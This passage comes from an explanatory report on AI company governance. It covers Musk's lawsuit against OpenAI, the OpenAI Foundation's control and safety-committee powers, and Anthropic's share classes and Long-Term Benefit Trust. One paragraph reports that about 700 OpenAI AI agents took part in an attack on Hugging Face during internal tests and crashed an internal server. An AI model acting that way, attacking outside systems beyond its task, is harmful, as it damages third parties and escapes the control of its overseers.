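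The three-year limit on the trust claim made August 2021 the critical date. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually, and disclosed so little, that he did not understand what had happened until 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit business in 2018, and Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. After the verdict he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though the judge had suggested he would struggle (Fortune, 2026). His lawyers were preparing the appeal, and a second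 phase of the trial, on his antitrust claims, might follow (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

OpenAI's victory therefore does not establish that its restructuring was lawful. As Musk's lawyer pointed out to the Daily Journal, the jury made no finding on whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. The case also shows why a mission can be hard to enforce in court. When a company changes in small steps, a plaintiff who sues after the first step may have little to complain about, but one who waits for proof may miss the deadline. The January ruling on standing mainly helps donors who attach conditions to their gifts, and an appeals court could still disagree with it.

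### Could anyone enforce the OpenAI Charter?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

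If a rival reached that point and OpenAI kept competing, the rival would have trouble suing for breach of contract, because it had given OpenAI nothing in return for the promise and the two had never agreed on terms. OpenAI could also say that the rival did not share its values, or that the rival's chance of success was only 40%. If the two companies did sign an agreement to stop competing, they might have to defend it under antitrust law.

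A fraud claim would not be much easier. As Gonzalez Rogers explained in her January ruling, a broken promise can be fraud in California if the person who made it never intended to keep it and someone else reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the promise might be able to show reliance. But if OpenAI meant what it wrote in 2018 and changed its mind later, the engineer would lose.

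An attorney general might use the document as evidence of how OpenAI's nonprofit understood its charitable purpose, but would then be enforcing that purpose rather than the promise to stop competing. OpenAI's staff and the public can hold the company to the promise by embarrassing it, but probably not by suing.

### How a company can drop its mission

A company can change or remove the mission in its charter by amending the charter. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can become an ordinary company this way, just as an ordinary company can become a PBC. Normally the board proposes the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it.

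Delaware used to make such changes harder. When the Delaware General Assembly created the PBC, it gave shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares if the company made certain amendments. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on these rights and on the special votes that some amendments and mergers required. The legislature has since removed those rules, and the section that replaced them deals only with nonprofits. Removing the rules made it easier for ordinary companies to take on a public mission and for PBCs to abandon theirs.

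xAI gave up its mission with little notice. Musk had set the company up in Nevada in 2023 with the stated aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended its benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* traced the change to records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state. A year after the change, Fortune's article on OpenAI's restructuring still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs.

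Musk controlled xAI, so he had few other people to persuade. In a company with thousands of shareholders, the board would have to ask for their votes openly, and a mission guardian with veto-carrying shares could refuse. A charity's board has much less freedom. It may be able to broaden the charity's purpose for the future, but it generally needs consent from a court or attorney general to use existing assets for a different purpose.

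### Does PBC status make a difference?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written on AI companies' governance with Idan Reiter, argues that becoming a PBC did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem (Fortune, 2026). Sceptics can find plenty of support in the statute, since directors can give the public benefit very little weight and still be safe in court. The people who might object most have no standing to sue, and the shareholders who can sue will often prefer higher profits. A board that cares only about money could run a PBC almost exactly like any other company, apart from writing a report every two years.

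Public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors who want to put the mission first. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies already have wide discretion, and they can usually defend spending on safety as good for the company in the long run. Their defense is weaker if they admit that a decision will cost shareholders money and that they made it for someone else's sake. The two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, adopted a plan to stop eBay from ever taking it over, because they wanted to preserve its culture of public service. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down the plan, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to defend a policy that openly rejected making the company more valuable for its shareholders.

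Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could openly justify a decision by its public benefit, even if shareholders would earn less. If a rival offered to buy the company for $100 billion and planned to close its safety team, an ordinary board that had decided to sell would usually have to seek the best price. A PBC's board could accept $90 billion from a more careful buyer and explain that the public benefit was worth the difference. It could also delay a profitable model for the public's benefit without pretending that the company would recover the lost profit.

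The protection helps only if the directors want to use it. Companies could strengthen the duty by stating in their charters that failing to balance the three interests is a breach of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages, or by requiring an outside audit of the mission. Even then, shareholders who disliked a cautious board could replace it at the next election, unless someone else had the power to choose the directors.

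## Can a nonprofit foundation hold OpenAI to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation has the formal power to hold OpenAI to its mission. It can replace every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The one time OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within four days.

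### A board without shareholders

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) created a "non-stock corporation", so no investor could vote the directors out.

When OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors could earn a capped profit but could not choose the directors. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft supplied more than 90% of the early investment but had only a right to approve some transactions and no majority on the board. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later changes, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

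The nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, staff or a court.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board reinstated him under pressure from investors and after nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

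The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. They could have continued much of their work there, leaving the board with legal authority over a company with almost no employees. Together, investors and staff had something close to a veto over Altman's dismissal, even though they had no vote on it.

That veto does not necessarily favour safety. Many employees own shares, so a board that slows the company down costs them money. Lopatto and Field reported that Josh Achiam, who joined as a safety researcher and is now the company's chief futurist, holds millions of dollars of OpenAI shares and has sold more than $10 million worth. Staff could also threaten to leave over a reckless release, though in 2023 they used that threat to restore a chief executive.

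Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, sees Altman's 2023 firing as a safety intervention that backfired. He points out in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading researchers have left. He and Idan Reiter use the case to argue that mission guardians can damage the mission they want to protect. But the independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The board also gave employees very little reason to set aside their loyalty to Altman. If the review was right, nobody has yet seen how OpenAI's staff would react to a board that removed a chief executive over a specific danger and explained what it was.

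### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder, with a stake that press reports put at about $30 billion. Attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the company, because they supervise charities and not PBCs.

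Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. Opponents argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that removing the nonprofit's control would therefore breach a duty to its beneficiaries, however good its grants were.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it did not concede that its critics were right. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complained of "serious misconceptions" in a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings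 and Bonta.

OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off an unwanted bid from Musk. Such rights protect a mission from investors, and they also protect managers from investors if the holders are loyal to management.

| Period | Who chose the leaders of the business | Who could remove them |
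|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board |
| 2019–2025 | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board |
| December 2024 plan, later dropped | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | Shareholders |
| Since October 2025 | Foundation appoints the company's directors, who choose the chief executive | Foundation can remove any director; shareholders can remove some by a two-thirds vote |

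### What the 2025 agreements require

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had set its conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection with very similar terms.

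The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

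The foundation can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders under the company's charter, although shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If it voted them all to keep a director, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove that director. If new share issues cut its holding to 15%, they would need about 78%. The other shareholders could not choose the replacement in either case, but directors might still become more attentive to investors.

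On safety and security, the agreements go well beyond ordinary PBC law by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If the safety team asked for more time to test a model, OpenAI's directors could not weigh the lost sales, as another PBC's directors could. But a board that wanted to release the model could probably still argue that doing so early served the mission, perhaps because patients would benefit sooner or because a less careful rival was about to launch.

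The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company and the foundation also agreed to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions. An approval right makes the company wait until the committee agrees, whereas a power to halt works only if the committee notices the danger and acts in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's work needs approval.

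The agreements only partly separate the two boards. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, and the foundation had to have a second such director within a year. The chair attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

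OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

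California gets notice of changes but cannot veto them, so if its attorney general objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but sets no penalty for a breach. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do, perhaps after the model was already on sale. Still, OpenAI cannot leave the agreement without the state's written consent, and the attorney general keeps all existing powers over charities. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". She has said that her office is willing to go to court.

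In principle, both officials could act if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This makes the foundation much more accountable than a purely private guardian, but enforcement depends on two elected officials with many other cases.

### The foundation's money

The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

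In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Its earlier direct stake was only about 2%, according to press reports from 2023, so it is much better off under the new structure unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. The caps were designed for that case. If AGI captured a large share of the world economy, the old structure would have sent most of the gains to the nonprofit, whereas shareholders now receive them in proportion to their holdings. OpenAI has not published enough detail about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to say how much the nonprofit lost.

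The foundation's financial stake in OpenAI also complicates its role as a guardian. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a release delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the foundation about $10 billion. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain worry that the warrant gives it another reason to favour speed. The foundation could also sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity, because it would have more money to spend on curing diseases.

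OpenAI has pledged $25 billion for health research and for "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks, but has set no date for spending it. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its programmes cover diseases, jobs, AI resilience and local communities, and it has since announced projects on public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

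One billion dollars is about 0.5% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of how OpenAI had kept its commitments, compared this with the 5% that US private foundations must spend each year, which would be about $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation is new and its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company. Selling those shares faster would also leave it with fewer votes to defend a director whom investors wanted to remove. The campaigners' criticism of where some of the money goes is stronger. The foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their parts from company funds. If the foundation is covering costs that OpenAI would otherwise have met, OpenAI's shareholders benefit.

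### How independent are the guardians?

Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on both. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to let the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business can spot problems earlier, and two hostile boards might paralyse the company. But oversight is useful mainly when the two goals conflict, and then the same nine people have to supervise themselves. They must take a yearly course on their separate duties to each board.

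Ellen Aprill, the tax-law scholar, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she also told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some of these directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

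Fried makes almost the opposite criticism. He argues that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board of 2023 was, and that investors need protection from them. He expects no trouble soon, because Altman selected the current board, but believes a structure has to work for decades, including under less friendly successors. He and the campaigners could both be right. The present directors may be too close to the company to restrain it, while a future board could use the same powers in ways that harm both investors and the mission.

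Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee and for almost a year was the only director on the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The committee has become more independent. When Kolter joined it in 2024, Altman was a member, according to OpenAI. The company reorganised it that September under Kolter, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members, The Decoder reported. All three now sit on the company's board too.

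Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

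His appointment, just before the deadline, gave the foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board. Jennings required only that there be two. California's condition was more oddly worded: "at least one current" foundation director, besides the committee's chair, had to serve only on the foundation's board. This could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. OpenAI instead added a newcomer, so the number of shared directors did not fall.

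A company that wanted a quiet committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He owns no OpenAI shares. Some readers objected that a director could no longer speak frankly about the company, and he acknowledged that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. But he and Kolter would need the support of at least one other committee member to outvote the rest.

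### Has the committee stopped a release?

The committee has delayed some models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers want. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models or the dangers, and the delays may have come before the 2025 agreements. No public record shows the committee ordering a halt against the company's wishes, so nobody knows whether its power would hold in a serious dispute.

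Release decisions usually start outside the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can intervene, but it sees a decision that Altman's staff have prepared. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

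In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the company and its framework. The slowdown is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the foundation forced it to.

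Weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI disclosed a failure that power over releases could not have prevented, because it happened during internal tests. About 700 of the company's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have stepped in if it knew about the problem, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it. The company later put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

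A committee of part-time directors would struggle to follow events at that speed. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company that his committee oversees. In September 2026 the campaigners found no public sign that the foundation had its own oversight staff, and it had no chief executive. At the trial Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A few full-time investigators who reported only to Kolter would probably help more than another clause in the agreements, because the committee can act only on dangers it hears about.

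### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI has delayed its IPO until the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, had put the valuation they were offering at $1.2 trillion.

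A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, because the rights of the Class N shares could not change without the foundation's consent. But it would probably dilute the foundation's 26% stake and bring in shareholders who had no part in the 2025 bargain. If they paid less for their shares because of the foundation's powers, OpenAI would have a reason to weaken those powers. Fried told Gioino that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," and that he would not be surprised if the company then asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

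## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing?

Anthropic's seven co-founders and a five-seat trust control the company, although others own about nine-tenths of it. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. If the founders and the trust disagreed, Anthropic's employees could decide which side prevailed.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November listing and a concurrent private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The investors who supplied that money got very little power in return. Anthropic had warned that buyers of its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

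### Five classes of shares

Before selling shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five share classes. The final prospectus in November kept the same division of votes among the founders, the trust and the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Special powers | Share of profits |
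|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | None | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | Company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few listed matters | No |

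Class F always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells, whereas founders who rely on shares with ten votes each lose some power whenever their company issues new stock. Each Anthropic founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and the seven together own around a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. A smaller stake would weaken the founders' motive to put profit first, but it would also give them less to lose if they ran the company badly.

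The seven founders are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The group leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no vote on general matters. If either company sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares would become Class A shares, but all Class A shares together would still have only 49.9% of the vote.

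Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds roughly another 5% of the company as 846.8 million Class N shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the fund could donate to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The second option is very broad, because Anthropic considers building frontier models necessary for its safety research.

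### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated aim rather than particular people. Its aim is the company's mission, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' interests against that mission and the interests of outsiders.

Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation they would lose nothing if a delayed release lowered the share price.

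Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this committee's work, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust has so much power over the board. Advance notice gives Amodei, a founder, time to object to a new trustee, but it does not give the committee a veto.

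Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust and is the only one of the original five trustees still on it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Paul Christiano, an original trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

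Before the listing, outsiders could read Anthropic's charter but not all the related agreements. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found on 7 October that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement, which contains the trust's own rules, nor a "voting agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. Such a voting agreement could limit whom the trust may appoint as a director, so loops asked the company to release both documents.

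### Electing a director

Shareholders elect three directors by general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats. Class F has 50.1% of the vote, so its candidate wins even if every Class A vote goes to someone else. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so four of them can choose all three directors.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F's votes are generally split in the same proportion as Class A's. For example, if 60% of Class A's votes favoured a candidate, 60% of Class F's would too, and the candidate would win. Outside investors therefore have hardly any influence on an election unless the founders are divided.

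The trust elects and removes the other four directors, a majority of one, although Zinner notes that one of these seats needs an additional approval. If the trust could not get approval for its candidate and the seat stayed empty, it would have chosen only three of the six remaining directors, which is not a majority.

The trust has already gone without a working majority on the board. Jay Kreps resigned from one of its seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust with three directors, against Dario Amodei and two others elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tied vote as chief executive, so for about five months his side could have outvoted the trust's. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized"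 members, which includes empty seats.

### Stopping the release of a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model could help criminals shut down a power grid, but managers still want to release it. Shareholders don't vote on releases, and neither does the trust. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees can give advice and change the directors.

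The board could stop the release, because it supervises the managers and can replace the chief executive. If the three directors elected by shareholders supported the release, all four directors appointed by the trust would have to oppose it. The trust could replace one who wavered, but only if it learned of the danger in time.

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about some actions that could greatly change the company. In the September 2026 charter, loops found that these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Selling customers access to a new model is not obviously a transfer of the model. Even where the trust is entitled to notice, it would have to persuade or replace directors to prevent the action.

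Four days before Anthropic filed the registration statement, Bilanz wrote that the trust could block important decisions. Both accounts could be right if the trust can veto only a few changes to the company's structure. For example, the September charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has more direct power because it can itself order a halt to a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust had appointed both to the board. Narasimhan works in an industry that must show its products are safe before selling them, but neither man made his career in AI.

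Investors and suppliers cannot vote to speed up a release, but their contracts with Anthropic can create similar pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported in October that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google then bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which left $10 billion of financing that Anthropic could still request. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

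Anthropic's bills are another reason to release models quickly. Contract payments of $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. Anthropic says its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is slightly less per month. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which then nearly doubled that amount. Anthropic might lose customers if it delayed a release by a few months, but it would be unlikely to go bankrupt.

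Anthropic may still be unwilling to delay. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the company would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thought Anthropic had understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to reassure investors. The trust's directors could overrule managers who were too reluctant to delay, but only if all four agreed.

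### Overruling or abolishing the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages. Earlier accounts that put the threshold at 85% of shareholders' votes describe the company when it was private, before Class F existed.

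In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that the override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The listing gave the founders more votes and the employees a new share class, Class E, which carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders cannot overrule the trust with 50.1% of the general vote alone, but can if the employees join them. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a plan for employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues.

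The founders' ability to overrule the trust depends heavily on the size of the required majorities. If the old figure of 85% applied to today's general vote, the founders' 50.1% would leave them 34.9 percentage points short. They would need about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own, so holders of just over 30% of Class A could save the trust. If the founders needed only a simple majority of employees, they would probably find the trust much easier to overrule.

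The same arithmetic also protects the trust from outside investors. Even if every Class A vote were cast to abolish it, that would be only 49.9% of the general vote. An investor who wanted a less cautious board would first have to persuade the founders.

OpenAI's employees helped restore Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to resign. Class E lets Anthropic's employees vote in such a dispute, which would damage the company less than a walkout. They could also vote to defend the trust against founders who had become reckless.

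But employees with shares would have the same financial reason to oppose a delay as OpenAI's employees, and some may have joined because they believed in the founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, the founders might well win the employees' votes, especially if the directors could not explain the danger without revealing confidential information. A board that expected to lose such a vote might never start the dispute.

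### What changes when the founders leave

Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their jointly owned company. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to cast the Class F votes. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could control 50.1% of the general vote.

When Class F disappears, Class A shareholders will hold the entire general vote and can elect three directors without the founders' approval. The trust will still choose the other four, because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

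Anthropic has made it hard for anyone to take over the board quickly after that. The directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only about a third of them will face election in any year. If the three seats elected by ordinary shareholders fell into different groups, a hostile buyer would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still not have a majority. Many large US companies have abandoned staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

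The trust's share could also end up with someone who has no commitment to Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard because those provisions leave directors wide discretion.

### For and against insulating the company from investors

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to the harm its models could do to outsiders. Customers, employees and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the public cannot make it pay for a cyberattack or a pandemic that its model made possible. Public benefit status lets directors weigh such harm, but on its own leaves them answerable only to shareholders. The trust gives four directors a different body to answer to, whose members do not profit from Anthropic's shares.

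This is a good argument for giving power to a disinterested trust, but a weaker one for giving it to the founders, who own billions of dollars of shares. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. But investors and the public have to trust that the founders' judgement will remain good as the company grows, and the only shareholders who can challenge it are in the minority.

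Companies whose founders keep control can do well for investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founder control may not have caused this success, since founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on it. Share prices are also a poor measure of harm to people outside the company.

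Insulation from investors can make a company less safe when the investors are the ones warning of harm. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could also raise a safety problem, but they could not outvote the founders if the founders were united.

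The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors and mostly from founders. It also means nobody else has a regular opportunity to replace trustees who stop paying attention. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has the leverage over its mission that California and Delaware used to win conditions from OpenAI. No known safety dispute has led the trust to use its power to remove directors. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was not yet ready to offer the arrangement as an example for others.

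Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its current members know a great deal about global health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. That may matter less than it seems, because their main task is to choose directors and stand by them under pressure. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has worked under pressure, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*.

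But the trustees would struggle to know when to intervene if they relied entirely on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model was. They could rely on staff less by giving the empty fifth seat to someone who has tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

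## Do AI companies keep their commitments when these become costly?

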